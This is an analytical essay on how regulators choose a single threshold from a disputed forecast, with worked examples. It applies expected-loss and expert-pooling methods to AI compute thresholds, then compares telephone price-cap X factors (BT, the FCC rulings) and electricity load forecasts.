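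Heim and Koessler point out that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a danger threshold needs to fall. The same capability becomes less dangerous if society learns to defend itself, or if the technology turns out to help defenders more than attackers. Regulators may also learn that the models they cover are harmless, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Cheaper chips are a weaker reason, because they bring more small developers over the threshold without making any model safer. A regulator who raises the threshold to spare those developers accepts more risk. Lowering the threshold eventually stops working. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a point at which a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model and nobody could monitor every chip.

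The EU's AI Act mixes two purposes for its thresholds, tracking the frontier and catching a fixed level of danger. It requires the Commission to amend the thresholds so that they "reflect the state of the art", and it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler reasonably conclude that the EU's threshold should move upwards with the frontier. But the same provision lists algorithmic improvements as a reason for amendment, and those justify a lower number if the aim is to catch a fixed level of danger. The Commission could therefore defend a move in either direction.

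A frontier threshold is easier to set than a danger threshold because it is relative and so needs no forecast of danger. The rest of this section covers how to set a danger threshold, which does need such a forecast.

### Weighing the two kinds of error

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds are sharp boundaries. A regulator can still ask how much training compute it takes to make a model dangerous enough to justify the law's duties. Nobody knows this amount, called the danger point here, so the regulator has to work with a forecast that spreads the probability over many values.

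Suppose undercoverage does harm *L* for each factor of ten by which the threshold is too high, and overcoverage does harm *c* for each factor of ten by which it is too low. Let *p* be the chance that danger begins below the threshold. Raising the threshold slightly increases undercoverage if danger begins below it and reduces overcoverage if danger begins above it. Per factor of ten, the expected increase in harm is *p* × *L* and the expected reduction is (1 − *p*) × *c*. The regulator should set the threshold where these are equal, which is where *p* = *c*/(*c* + *L*).

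The following example uses invented figures. The forecast is a bell curve centred on 10^26, with a standard deviation of 0.7 powers of ten, and undercoverage is nine times as costly as overcoverage. The regulator should then accept a 10 percent chance that danger begins below the threshold. On a bell curve that point lies 1.28 standard deviations below the centre, at 10^25.1, or about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Other cost ratios and a wider forecast give these results:

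| Cost of undercoverage relative to overcoverage | Acceptable chance that danger begins below the threshold | Threshold, standard deviation 0.7 | Threshold, standard deviation 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 10^26.0 | 10^26.0 |
| 3 times | 25% | 10^25.5 | 10^25.1 |
| 9 times | 10% | 10^25.1 | 10^24.2 |
| 99 times | 1% | 10^24.4 | 10^22.7 |

When missing a dangerous model is worse than covering a safe one, greater uncertainty about where danger begins justifies a lower threshold, even if the best guess stays the same. In that case, a developer who argues that nobody knows where danger begins is giving regulators a reason to lower the threshold.

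The rule comes from the study of other forecasts. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) explains it for people who act on weather forecasts. Someone who pays for each unit of protection, and loses more for each unit of shortfall, should protect up to a percentile of the forecast determined by the ratio of the two costs. For instance, if protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, it is worth buying whenever the chance of rain is above 10 percent.

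The rule assumes that losses rise linearly with the size of the error. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) shows in general terms that a different assumption gives a different answer. One of its alternatives lets the loss from one kind of error grow exponentially. Under that formula, the threshold in the example would be 10^25.4 if the harm from undercoverage grew about tenfold with each power of ten, and 10^24.9 if it grew a hundredfold.

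A regulator also needs to forecast where the danger point will be on the date the threshold applies. If Epoch's estimate of the rate of efficiency gains is right, the forecast in the example will be centred on 10^25 a year from now instead of 10^26. It will also be wider, because that rate is uncertain. With the same nine-to-one costs, the threshold would have to fall from 10^25.1 to about 10^23.9 within that year.

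Since 2010, New Zealand's Commerce Commission has chosen a percentile in this way when setting the return that energy networks may earn on their investments. Nobody can observe the return that investors require, according to Frontier Economics, a consultancy that advised the owner of the national grid. Its summary of the Commission's reasoning is that allowing too little probably harms customers more than allowing somewhat too much, because companies may invest too little and service may get worse. The Commission therefore aims above the middle of its estimate. It began at the 75th percentile and lowered this after a court challenge, according to Oxera's *Review of the percentile of the WACC distribution* (2023). The Commission's *Regulatory Amendments* (2014) set the percentile at the 67th, within the range it considered reasonable, from the 60th to the 75th.

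If harm grows in proportion to the size of the error, the 75th percentile would imply that setting the return too low is three times as harmful as setting it too high by the same amount, and the 67th would imply that it is twice as harmful. The Commission's draft rules for fibre-optic networks used the 50th percentile instead, according to an industry statement in Scoop's *ComCom's draft fibre input methodologies decision*.

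### Combining experts who disagree

The calculation so far used one forecast, but regulators usually have several. Suppose one expert centres the danger point on 10^25 and another on 10^27, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 powers of ten. The regulator trusts both equally and again wants a threshold with a 10 percent chance that danger begins below it.

One method is to pool the forecasts by averaging the probabilities the two experts give for each possible value. The second expert sees almost no chance of danger below 10^25, so the pooled chance reaches 10 percent where the first expert's reaches 20 percent, at 10^24.6. The other method is to average the experts' centres, which gives a bell curve centred on 10^26 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its 10 percent point is 10^25.4, six times the pooled figure.

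The second method is misleading because it leaves the experts' disagreement out of its measure of uncertainty. The pooled forecast has a standard deviation of 1.12, which reflects both the distance between the experts and each expert's own doubt. The averaged forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5 however far apart the experts are, and it is centred on a value that both of them consider unlikely. A regulator who used the averaged forecast to accept a 10 percent risk would set the threshold at 10^25.4, but the pooled forecast gives a 38 percent chance that danger begins below that point. Both methods give the same mean, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes, so a regulator who looks only at the central estimate will not notice the difference.

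Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, compared the two methods using 49 studies in which experts gave ranges for quantities in their own fields. He tested whether the true values fell inside the combined ranges about as often as they should. The second method, which statisticians call quantile averaging, failed the test in 28 studies, while pooling with equal weights failed in two.

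*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* found that quantile averaging beat pooling on professional forecasts of American economic growth and inflation. Pooling can make the range too wide. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves that this happens when each expert's range is about right, and *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) reaches a similar result for a broader set of accuracy measures. A regulator who pools such experts' forecasts will set the threshold lower than necessary.

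But that condition rarely holds. Only 140 of the 530 experts in Cooke's data passed the accuracy test individually. The condition also looks doubtful in the example. The two centres are four standard deviations apart, so wherever danger begins, it will be at least two standard deviations from what one of the experts expected. Professional economists forecasting next year's growth from the same statistics seldom disagree that much, which may explain why averaging works better for them. Experts on AI risk disagree far more, so pooling is the safer default for their forecasts.

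### Precaution or waiting

Many people in this debate would not start from a calculation, and some favour precaution instead. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety while data are scarce. The case for precaution depends on three premises: the harm would be hard to undo, good evidence will not arrive in time, and covering too many models would impose little burden.

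The first premise is strong for models that anyone can download because, as Raman and colleagues point out, a developer cannot recall them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, but can't undo the damage it has already done. The second premise is plausible for the worst harms. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for compute thresholds on this ground, saying that they let governments act before a model has capabilities nobody can control, and that tests can't cover every possible risk.

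The third premise depends on what the law requires of developers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that the threshold trigger a pause in development, which is a much heavier burden than filing a report. Suppose the nine-to-one ratio in the first example applied to a reporting duty, and a pause would make overcoverage ten times as harmful. The ratio would fall to 0.9, and the best threshold would rise from 10^25.1 to about 10^26. A regulator could therefore accept every precautionary claim about the danger and still need a higher threshold for a pause than for a report.

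Precaution also doesn't settle how large the margin of safety should be. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of roughly one power of ten to allow for future improvements in post-training. Raman and colleagues suggest setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities halfway to the level of a human expert. Both are sensible rules of thumb, but neither is based on a stated view of how bad each kind of error would be. In the first example, a buffer of one power of ten below the best guess is right only if undercoverage is about twelve times as bad as overcoverage. Someone who thinks it is three times as bad should want a buffer of half a power of ten.

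Others would wait for better evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain and changes so quickly that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her premise is well supported, since the estimates of efficiency gains in this section alone run from twofold to 400-fold a year.

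The argument for waiting also assumes that waiting does little harm and that useful evidence will arrive in the meantime. Waiting leaves every model uncovered, which has the same effect as setting a threshold too high for anyone to reach, and it does little harm only if no dangerous model appears before the regulator acts. Much of the evidence about model counts and efficiency is in company records, which nobody has to provide without a threshold. Heim and Koessler respond to Hooker that compute should serve only as a first filter. The argument for waiting is therefore a good reason to hold off on pauses and other burdensome duties, but a poor reason to hold off on reporting requirements.

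### Track records and least-worst regret

A regulator could also give more weight to the experts with better records. In Cooke's method, experts first answer questions from their own field whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The organisers then weight each expert by how often the true answers fell where the expert said they would and by how narrow the expert's ranges were. A study on a modest budget uses about ten such questions and at least four experts, so an AI regulator could afford one.

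The method works well on questions of the same kind. It had the best overall score in 40 of Cooke's 49 studies, and on average it beat equal weights on both reliability and precision. However, these comparisons used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) also found that the central estimates from weighted combinations were more accurate than those from equal weights.

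Weighting experts by past accuracy assumes that skill on questions that can be checked carries over to questions that can't. That assumption is doubtful for AI thresholds. Skill probably does carry over to forecasts of next year's efficiency gains or the size of the largest training run. For the chance of catastrophe, there is little evidence to go on, because accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with long-term beliefs in the 2022 forecasting tournament. A regulator could reasonably weight experts by past accuracy for the first kind of forecast and equally for the second.

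Weighting the experts differently also changes the threshold less than one might expect. In the two-expert example, giving the expert whose forecast centres on 10^27 three times the weight of the other raises the threshold only from 10^24.6 to 10^24.9. The more worried expert still holds a quarter of the weight, which is enough to bring the combined forecast to the regulator's 10 percent chance at about the same point. The threshold jumps to 10^25.8 only when that expert's weight falls to about a tenth.

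Another approach uses no probabilities and looks for a threshold that does tolerably well under every forecast. The usual version is least-worst regret. For each possible threshold and each forecast, the regulator calculates the regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best choice if that forecast were true, and then picks the threshold whose largest regret is smallest. If danger begins at either 10^25 or 10^27, and each power of ten of undercoverage is nine times as harmful as one of overcoverage, the answer is 10^25.2. This is 0.2 powers of ten too high in the first case and 1.8 too low in the second, so the two losses are equal, and any other threshold would make one of them larger.

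Least-worst regret suits a regulator who cannot defend any set of probabilities. Its weakness is that it assumes every forecast on the list is credible, even though the most extreme ones determine the threshold. The regulator's main decision is therefore which experts to include. If a third expert says that danger begins at 10^23, the threshold drops from 10^25.2 to 10^23.4. A regulator who pools forecasts could give that expert 5 percent of the weight, which would lower the threshold only from 10^24.6 to 10^24.4.

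Britain uses least-worst regret to decide how much electricity capacity to buy. The UK Government's *The Electricity Capacity Regulations 2014* (2014) sets the legal standard at an average of three hours a year in which supply falls short of demand. The Panel of Technical Experts' *2025 Report* (2025), an outside review of these calculations, advised the government to consider whether that standard still matched the appetite for risk implied by the actual targets. The Panel's *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) repeated the advice. A method without probabilities still accepts some level of risk, and in Britain that level seems to have moved away from the legal standard without anyone deciding that it should.

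### When the costs are in dispute too

One objection to the unequal-error rule is that *L* and *c* are as uncertain as the forecasts. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to quantify the harm. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracted the damage expected without AI. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They had to assume many of the other inputs. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any estimate.

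The New Zealand experience also supports the objection. Sapere, another consultancy, pointed out that the Commission's advisers disagreed about whether to count only consumers' welfare or that of society as a whole. It added that the width of the forecast was itself unknown. When Sapere corrected for this, the chances of loss at the 75th percentile were about the same as those the Commission's advisers had calculated for the 67th.

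Any threshold implies a ratio between *L* and *c*, even if nobody states it. On the forecast in the first example, a legislature that chooses 10^26 treats the two errors as equally bad, and one that chooses 10^25 treats undercoverage as twelve times as bad. Stating the ratio shows how much of the dispute depends on it. If one side thinks undercoverage is three times as bad and the other thinks thirty times, their thresholds differ by a factor of about seven, which is less than the gap between the two experts' danger points.

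A larger disagreement about harm matters more. The concerned and sceptical groups described earlier differed more than 160-fold on the chance of an existential catastrophe. If *L* is proportional to that chance, and the concerned group puts it at 80 times *c*, the sceptics put it at about half of *c*. With the same forecast of the danger point, the concerned group should want a threshold of 10^24.4 and the sceptics 10^26.3. More research on scaling or efficiency would not resolve this disagreement, because they already agree about those. How much weight to give a small chance of disaster is a political choice, and elected legislators have a better claim to make it than forecasters do.

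Electricity planners already state figures of this kind. Elia's *Adequacy & Flexibility Study 2026-2036* (2024), from Belgium's grid operator, explains that European rules calculate the acceptable hours of shortage a year by dividing the cost of new capacity by the value of the supply that customers would lose. Germany's standard is 2.77 hours and the Czech Republic's is 15, and a critic of either can ask which input justifies it.

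In New Zealand, stating the inputs has made the argument more specific but has not ended it. According to NZIER's *WACC uplift setting report* (2023), written for large electricity users, experts disagreed about the input values, the treatment of company tax and which investments to count when the Commission proposed moving from the 67th percentile to the 65th. NZIER called the effect on the companies' permitted revenue modest. The dispute still went to court, and in *First Gas v Commerce Commission* (2026) the New Zealand High Court had to consider whether the 65th or the 67th percentile was materially better for gas pipelines.

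## How telephone regulators set price limits on disputed productivity forecasts

Telephone regulators have had to pick one number from a disputed range since the 1980s, when governments began to limit what phone companies could charge instead of what they could earn. The limit is based on a forecast of how fast a company can cut its costs. In the United States, phone companies and their biggest customers submitted estimates that differed by more than three percentage points a year. Appeals courts twice sent the regulator's choice back because the regulator had not explained it.

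### Why regulators moved to price caps

A phone company without competitors can overcharge, so regulators have traditionally based its prices on its costs. Under this cost-plus method, the company may charge enough to cover its operating costs and taxes and earn a fair return on its capital. If it has invested $1 billion, the regulator allows a 10 percent annual return, and operating costs and taxes come to $400 million a year, it may collect $500 million a year from its customers.

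In *Price-Level Regulation and Its Reform*, Chen (2016) traces almost all of the method's faults to the company knowing its true costs far better than the regulator does. A company that can pass on any reasonable expense to customers has little reason to avoid it, and one that earns a return on every dollar of capital has a reason to invest too much. If the company also sells unregulated services, it can shift their costs into the regulated accounts so that telephone customers pay for them. The proceedings are also slow and expensive.

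A price cap limits how fast a company's prices may rise for several years at a time. The company keeps whatever it saves before the next review, so it has a reason to cut costs, and the regulator doesn't have to examine every expense.

Stephen Littlechild, a British economist, proposed such a cap for British Telecom (BT), the state telephone monopoly that Margaret Thatcher's government wanted to sell. He had ten working weeks to write his report, and he recalled inventing the formula between 5 and 7 January 1983, a week before the deadline (Ford and Plimmer, 2018). The formula let BT raise the average price of its regulated services by the rise in the retail prices index (RPI) minus X percentage points, where X stood for the productivity gains that customers should receive.

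Most price caps also adjust for shocks outside the company's control, which gives the general formula:

allowed price change = inflation − X ± adjustments for outside shocks

The cap on British Gas shows how the adjustment works. The World Bank's *Has Price Cap Regulation of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?* explains that X was 2 percent a year, while a separate term passed the cost of buying gas on to customers. Gas purchases made up nearly half of the company's costs. When gas became cheaper after privatisation, customers received the savings at once, so British Gas did not profit from a price fall it had not caused.

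### Why X is a forecast

Inflation in the whole economy is roughly the growth in the price of inputs, such as labour and equipment, minus the growth in productivity. A phone company's costs per unit of service change in the same way. X is the expected gap between the two:

X = (company's productivity growth − national productivity growth) + (national input price growth − company's input price growth)

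Suppose input prices rise 3 percent a year nationally and productivity rises 1 percent, so inflation is 2 percent. The phone company's input prices rise only 1 percent, because electronics are getting cheaper, and its productivity rises 4 percent, so its unit costs fall 3 percent a year. The formula gives an X of (4 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 5, and inflation minus X is −3 percent, which matches the fall in costs. But the regulator fixes X in advance, so the company's figures are guesses about the coming years, usually based on past years.

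Within days of the report's publication, Tim Eggar, a Conservative member of parliament, asked whether the formula assumed that BT was already efficient and that equipment would not become much cheaper (Hansard 1983). If either assumption was wrong, BT's costs would fall faster than X without any special effort, and BT would keep the difference.

A company therefore gains from a low X and its customers gain from a high one, at least until the company can no longer cover its costs. With inflation at 2 percent, an X of 5.3 lowers the cap by 3.3 percent a year, to 87.4 percent of its starting level after four years. An X of 6.5 lowers it by 4.5 percent a year, to 83.2 percent. If the company can cut its unit costs by 4.5 percent a year, the lower X gives it an extra profit of about 5 percent of revenue in the fourth year.

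Littlechild (2014) describes competition as a "rivalrous discovery process". On that view, nobody knows the lowest cost of providing a service until rivals have tried to undercut each other, so regulators cannot find it by studying a monopoly's past costs, however good the data.

### British Telecom's rising X

The government set BT's first X at 3 before selling the company in 1984. Over the next nine years X more than doubled:

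| From | X | What prompted the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 3 | The government wanted a cap in place before the sale |
| 1989 | 4.5 | BT had earned high profits under the first cap |
| 1991 | 6.25 | A review of competition brought BT's profitable international calls under the cap |
| 1993 | 7.5 | The regulator, Oftel, judged that BT was still earning too much and could cut its costs further |

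An X of 3 lowers prices by about 14 percent relative to inflation over five years, and an X of 7.5 would lower them by about 32 percent. The initial X of 3 was probably too low, but the later increases don't show exactly how much too low, because the 1991 figure covered more services and a cap is supposed to make a company find savings that nobody could have forecast. BT may have made some of the productivity gains that justified a higher X in 1993 only because it had been allowed to profit from them since 1984.

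Each revision was also partly a negotiation. BT could accept the regulator's proposal or let the dispute go to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, a competition tribunal that the World Bank compares to a court of appeal. Beesley and Littlechild (1989), in *The Regulation of Privatized Monopolies in the United Kingdom*, found that price caps left more room for bargaining than American cost-plus regulation did. They also thought price regulation was likely to work better where technology changes slowly, but telephone technology was changing quickly.

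Littlechild later had to reset caps himself as Britain's electricity regulator. In *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*, Littlechild (2024) recounts how he revised the caps of fourteen electricity distribution companies between 1993 and 1995. He proposed unprecedented price cuts, but the press thought he should have tightened the government's original caps sooner and then cut prices further.

He corrected the error in the old forecast separately from making the new one. The companies' prices were too high to begin with. If he had used X alone to bring their total revenue down to the right amount, prices would have had to end the period well below their long-term level. He therefore ordered a one-time cut to reflect savings the companies had already made, then set X at 2 to reflect only the savings he expected next.

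### The American factor: from 3.3 to 5.3

In 1990 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone services in the United States, adopted price caps for the largest local phone companies. The caps applied to access charges, the fees that long-distance companies paid local ones to connect the two ends of a call. So long-distance companies such as AT&T and MCI wanted a high X, and the local companies wanted a low one.

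The FCC based its first X on two studies, according to *Bell Atlantic Telephone Companies v. Federal Communications Commission* (1996), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington. One study covered the years since 1984, when the Bell telephone monopoly was broken up, and found that local companies' productivity had grown 3.5 percent a year. The other went back to 1928 and found growth of 2.1 percent. The FCC took the average, 2.8 percent, and added a "consumer productivity dividend" of 0.5 percentage points because it expected the caps themselves to make companies more efficient, which brought X to 3.3 percent.

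The post-1984 study contained one very odd figure, for 1984. Several parties wanted the FCC to leave it out, but the FCC kept it as relevant evidence. Without it, the study would have given 5.0 percent instead of 3.5 percent.

The FCC knew that X might be wrong and added a safeguard called sharing. A company whose return on investment rose above a set level had to return part of the excess, usually half, to customers through lower prices the next year. Companies could also choose an X of 4.3 and keep more of their profit. A company that expected large savings had a reason to choose the higher figure, so its choice revealed some of what it knew about its costs.

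The FCC expected sharing to be rare, but by 1993 all seven regional Bell companies were earning enough to trigger it. That was good evidence that 3.3 had been too low. When the FCC reviewed the cap, however, the two sides offered estimates of 2.3 and 5.9 percent. Most of the gap came from decisions about what to count:

| Estimate | Percent a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run study, 1990 | 2.1 | Productivity from 1928 to 1989 |
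| Local companies' study | 2.3 | Growth in output per unit of all inputs |
| Post-1984 study, 1990 | 3.5 | Includes the odd 1984 figure |
| FCC study using the local companies' data | 4.8 | 1985 to 1990, also counting the difference in input prices |
| Post-1984 study, recalculated | 5.0 | Leaves out 1984 |
| MCI's study | 5.9 | Leaves out 1984 and ignores the long-run study |

The FCC concluded in 1995 that it could not yet settle on a method. It temporarily kept the old one but dropped the 1984 figure, which raised the minimum X to 4.0. Companies could instead choose 4.7, with a higher profit threshold for sharing, or 5.3, with no sharing. Companies that had used 3.3 had to lower their caps by 0.7 percent for each year they had done so, which brought their prices to where an X of 4.0 would have put them.

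The local companies sued, arguing among other things that the FCC had been wrong to drop the 1984 figure after choosing to keep it in 1990. The court upheld the change. An agency may change its mind about weak evidence if it can point to what it has learned. The 1990 decision had been close, and since then the FCC had seen four years of high profits and a new study that showed nothing unusual in 1984.

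### The 6.5 percent factor and the 1999 judgment

In 1997 the FCC chose a permanent method, based on the formula for X given above, and used it to calculate what X would have been in each year from 1986 to 1995. AT&T's economists submitted their own yearly estimates, which were about a point higher on average. The D.C. Circuit's *United States Telephone Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1999) reproduces both sets, with averages that differ by starting year:

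| Average up to 1995, starting in | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC estimate (percent) | 5.2 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| AT&T estimate (percent) | 6.2 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

The FCC drew a reasonable range of 5.2 to 6.3 percent from these and chose 6.0. It then added the same 0.5-point dividend as in 1990, for a total of 6.5. The new factor applied to every company under the caps, and the FCC said when it announced the decision that all of them should be able to match or beat that factor.

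The FCC also abolished sharing. Under the 1995 rules, a company with an X of 4.0 had to give customers back half of its profit above a 12.25 percent return and all of it above 16.25 percent. The FCC decided that sharing weakened the incentive to cut costs and encouraged companies to move costs into the services subject to it. But without sharing, customers would get no money back if X turned out too low.

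The local companies calculated, and nobody disputed, that each tenth of a point in X changed the industry's access charges by $23 million. Raising X from 5.3 to 6.5 therefore cost them about $276 million in the first year. With 2 percent inflation and no change in the number of calls, the difference would have grown to almost $1 billion a year by the fourth year and totaled about $2.5 billion over the four years.

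The local companies challenged the 6.5 percent as too high, while MCI and a group of large telephone users attacked other parts of the order as too generous. In May 1999 the court rejected most of the challenges but sent 6.5 back to the FCC for a better explanation. It found fault with every reason the FCC had given for choosing 6.0:

- The FCC had given less weight to the 1986–95 average because it thought the 1986 estimate, −0.5 percent, was improbably low. The court replied that being different from the other years doesn't make a figure wrong. In earlier cases agencies had shown why an outlier was unreliable.
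- It had given less weight to the 1991–95 average because the low 1992 estimate came from a jump in national productivity. The court called this "mystifying", since X is by definition a comparison with the national economy.
- It had relied on an upward trend in the last few years of data. The court saw a cycle instead: X rose until 1990, fell until 1992 and then rose again. The two parts of the formula showed no trend of their own and were "thrashing about wildly".
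- It had used AT&T's estimates to justify a figure near the top of the range. But it had already adopted the parts of AT&T's method that it found reasonable, so the remaining difference presumably came from the parts it had rejected.

The court also rejected the FCC's justification for the 0.5-point dividend. The dividend had made sense in 1990 because the productivity data predated price caps. By 1997, half of the data came from companies already under the caps, so it presumably included the extra efficiency the caps produced. The FCC's lawyers argued that ending sharing would improve incentives again. The court accepted that this could justify some dividend, but the FCC had never explained why it should be the same size as before.

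The figures for 1992 to 1995 also show why the carriers' 1994 study and the FCC's could differ so much. Over those four years, local companies' productivity grew an average of only about 1.8 points a year faster than the nation's. The other 3.3 points of X came from input prices, which rose more slowly for phone companies than for the rest of the economy. An economist who expected this input-price advantage to disappear could accept all the FCC's productivity data and still forecast an X of less than 2.

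The FCC's data were imprecise, and better reasoning could not have changed that. Its ten yearly estimates ran from −0.5 to 8.8 percent. Their average was 5.2 percent, with a standard error of about 0.8 points if the years are treated as independent, so the data were too imprecise to distinguish a true value of 5.2 from one of 6.0. That difference was worth $184 million a year. The FCC's range of 5.2 to 6.3 percent was narrower than this uncertainty warranted because it came from averages of largely the same years.

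The judges offered no opinion on what X should be, and the local companies had to file new prices within weeks, according to the law firm WilmerHale. The court therefore suspended its ruling, first until April 2000 and then until the end of June. The unexplained 6.5 percent stayed in force in the meantime.

### The CALLS settlement

While the FCC was reconsidering X, some of the parties negotiated a five-year plan. Their group, the Coalition for Affordable Local and Long Distance Service (CALLS), brought together AT&T and Sprint with four local companies, Bell Atlantic, BellSouth, GTE and SBC. The FCC adopted a modified version of the plan in May 2000.

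The plan kept X at 6.5 percent, but the FCC's *Order on Remand* (2003) explains that X now set how fast per-minute charges would fall towards fixed targets, such as 0.55 cents a minute for the regional Bell companies, instead of measuring productivity. Once a company reached its target, X would equal inflation, which would freeze the cap. Per-minute charges fell by $2.1 billion immediately, and the long-distance members promised to pass the savings on to their customers. In exchange, local companies could charge households more for each line, with the monthly maximum rising gradually from $3.50 to $6.50. A new fund of $650 million a year would support service in areas where it was expensive to provide.

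The settlement avoided the argument over productivity because the parties could trade concessions. A local company could accept lower per-minute charges if it could collect a higher charge on each line. The main disagreement was then over the targets, which the coalition had also proposed, rather than the forecast. Households paid the line charge, but the coalition included only phone companies.

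Consumer groups went to court and won on two points in *Texas Office of Public Utility Counsel v. Federal Communications Commission* (Fifth Circuit, 2001). The FCC had argued that the 1999 judgment no longer mattered because X was no longer a productivity forecast. The court answered that the FCC still had to explain why 6.5 percent was a better rate of reduction than 0.065 or 65 percent.

The court also sent the $650 million fund back to the FCC. Six studies' estimates of the right amount ranged from $250 million to $3.9 billion, and the FCC had relied heavily on an agreement on $650 million among companies with opposing interests. The court called this a "Goldilocks approach" because the FCC took the figure to be just right when some parties thought it too big and others too small. The court held that even unanimous agreement among private parties does not relieve an agency of the duty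 to use its own judgment.

The FCC kept 6.5 percent in 2003. It explained that an immediate drop to the targets could harm competition and give companies and customers no time to adjust, while a very slow reduction would delay the benefits. It looked for a rate that would suit the widest range of companies, be easy to understand, and have the best support in the evidence, and concluded that 6.5 percent fitted best. This explanation is easier to defend than the one from 1997, because to justify a pace of change the FCC had to show that the transition would be tolerable, not that productivity would grow at a particular rate.

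### The 2 percent factor of 2017

In 2017, the FCC again used a productivity forecast, this time for business data services, the dedicated lines that companies lease to connect their offices. In a draft order that March, the FCC (2017) proposed ending price regulation where there was enough competition and keeping price caps elsewhere, with an X of 2 percent. It adopted that X the following month.

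With inflation at 2 percent, the new factor of 2 percent would hold prices level, while four years at a factor of 6.5 percent would have cut them by almost 17 percent. The new factor applied only to future years, so it did not require the kind of correction for past gains that the FCC had ordered in 1995.

Phone companies and their customers again went to court. In 2018 the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck down the part of the order that freed certain transport lines from price regulation, because the FCC had not given the public proper notice. It rejected all the other challenges, so the 2 percent factor stayed in place. The court had to decide only whether the FCC's decision was lawful and reasonable, so the forecast may have been no more accurate than the earlier ones.

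### Defending one point in the range

The FCC's second attempt to justify the size of its $650 million fund is a better model for choosing a disputed number than any of its decisions on X. In 2003 it reviewed each study, corrected some and explained what was wrong with others. That narrowed the range of estimates from $250 million–$3.9 billion to $593 million–$978 million.

The FCC then explained why it preferred a figure near the bottom of the range. If the fund turned out too small, the companies could recover the difference through other charges, and the FCC could easily increase the fund later. If it was too large, it would subsidise inefficient companies and be hard to cut. The FCC didn't choose the lowest figure because that would have left another $57 million in charges it wanted to phase out. These reasons don't prove that $650 million was exactly right, but the Fifth Circuit hadn't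 asked for proof. The FCC's reasoning follows the same logic as the unequal-error rule in the previous section.

The FCC could have defended a high X in 1997 in the same way. Companies had some protection if X was too high, because a company whose return fell below 10.25 percent could raise its prices. But the FCC had just abolished sharing, which left customers with no protection if X was too low. That imbalance was a sensible reason to choose 6.0 over 5.2, and it did not require the FCC to dismiss the 1986 estimate or find a trend in four years of data. This argument was not among the reasons the court reviewed.

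Such an argument works only if the range fairly represents the disagreement. The parties' estimates in the 1990s ran from 2.3 percent to more than 7 percent, but the FCC's 1997 range was barely one point wide. Most of the narrowing came from decisions about which years to use and whether phone companies would keep paying less for their inputs. Those decisions moved X by more than the final choice between 5.2 and 6.3 percent could, so they needed at least as much explanation.

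## Electricity demand forecasts and who pays when they are wrong

A telephone regulator who chooses the wrong X can correct it at the next review, but an electricity regulator who accepts a load forecast (a projection of future demand) that is too high can leave customers paying for an unneeded power station for forty years. American regulators made this mistake in the 1970s, and they now face similar forecasts because data centre developers are requesting enormous amounts of power.

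### How a forecast becomes a bill

To decide how much capacity to build, a utility first forecasts its peak, the highest demand it expects at any moment in a future year. It adds a reserve for breakdowns and subtracts the capacity it already has. Suppose it forecasts a peak of 12,000 megawatts (MW) in ten years, wants a 15 percent reserve, and owns plants that can produce 12,800 MW. It will need 13,800 MW, so it is 1,000 MW short, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. It asks the state's utility commission for permission to build a plant. Once the plant is running, the commission sets prices in a rate case, a formal proceeding with sworn testimony, and adds the plant's cost to the capital on which the company earns a return.

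If the plant costs $2 billion, lasts 40 years and earns a 10 percent return, customers pay $250 million for it in the first year, before fuel and wages. Of this, $50 million repays part of the cost and $200 million is the return. If the forecast was 8 percent too high and the peak turns out to be 11,100 MW, the old plants would have been enough, but customers still owe the $250 million.

Shareholders can gain even from a plant that stands idle. If regulators allow a 10 percent return on a $2 billion investment and investors would have accepted 8 percent, shareholders earn an extra $40 million a year. They would not have earned it if a lower forecast had kept the utility from building the plant. In 1962, the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described how cost-plus regulation gave telephone companies the same incentive to overinvest.

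A high forecast can still be made in good faith. Blackouts usually do more harm than spare capacity, so under the unequal-error rule even an honest planner should aim above the middle of the range. A regulator who sees only the final number can't tell how much was added out of caution and how much for profit.

### The forecasts of the 1970s

American electricity use grew 7.4 percent a year in the 1960s, fast enough to double within a decade. Growth then slowed to 4.2 percent a year in the 1970s and 3.0 percent in the 1980s, according to *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025).

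The industry was slow to accept the change. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, published a national forecast every year from 1974. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) reports that these forecasts were too high and that NERC lowered its projected growth rate each year. The rate fell from more than 7 percent in 1974 to about 3 percent by the early 1980s. On a chart, the successive forecasts spread out like a fan above the line of actual demand.

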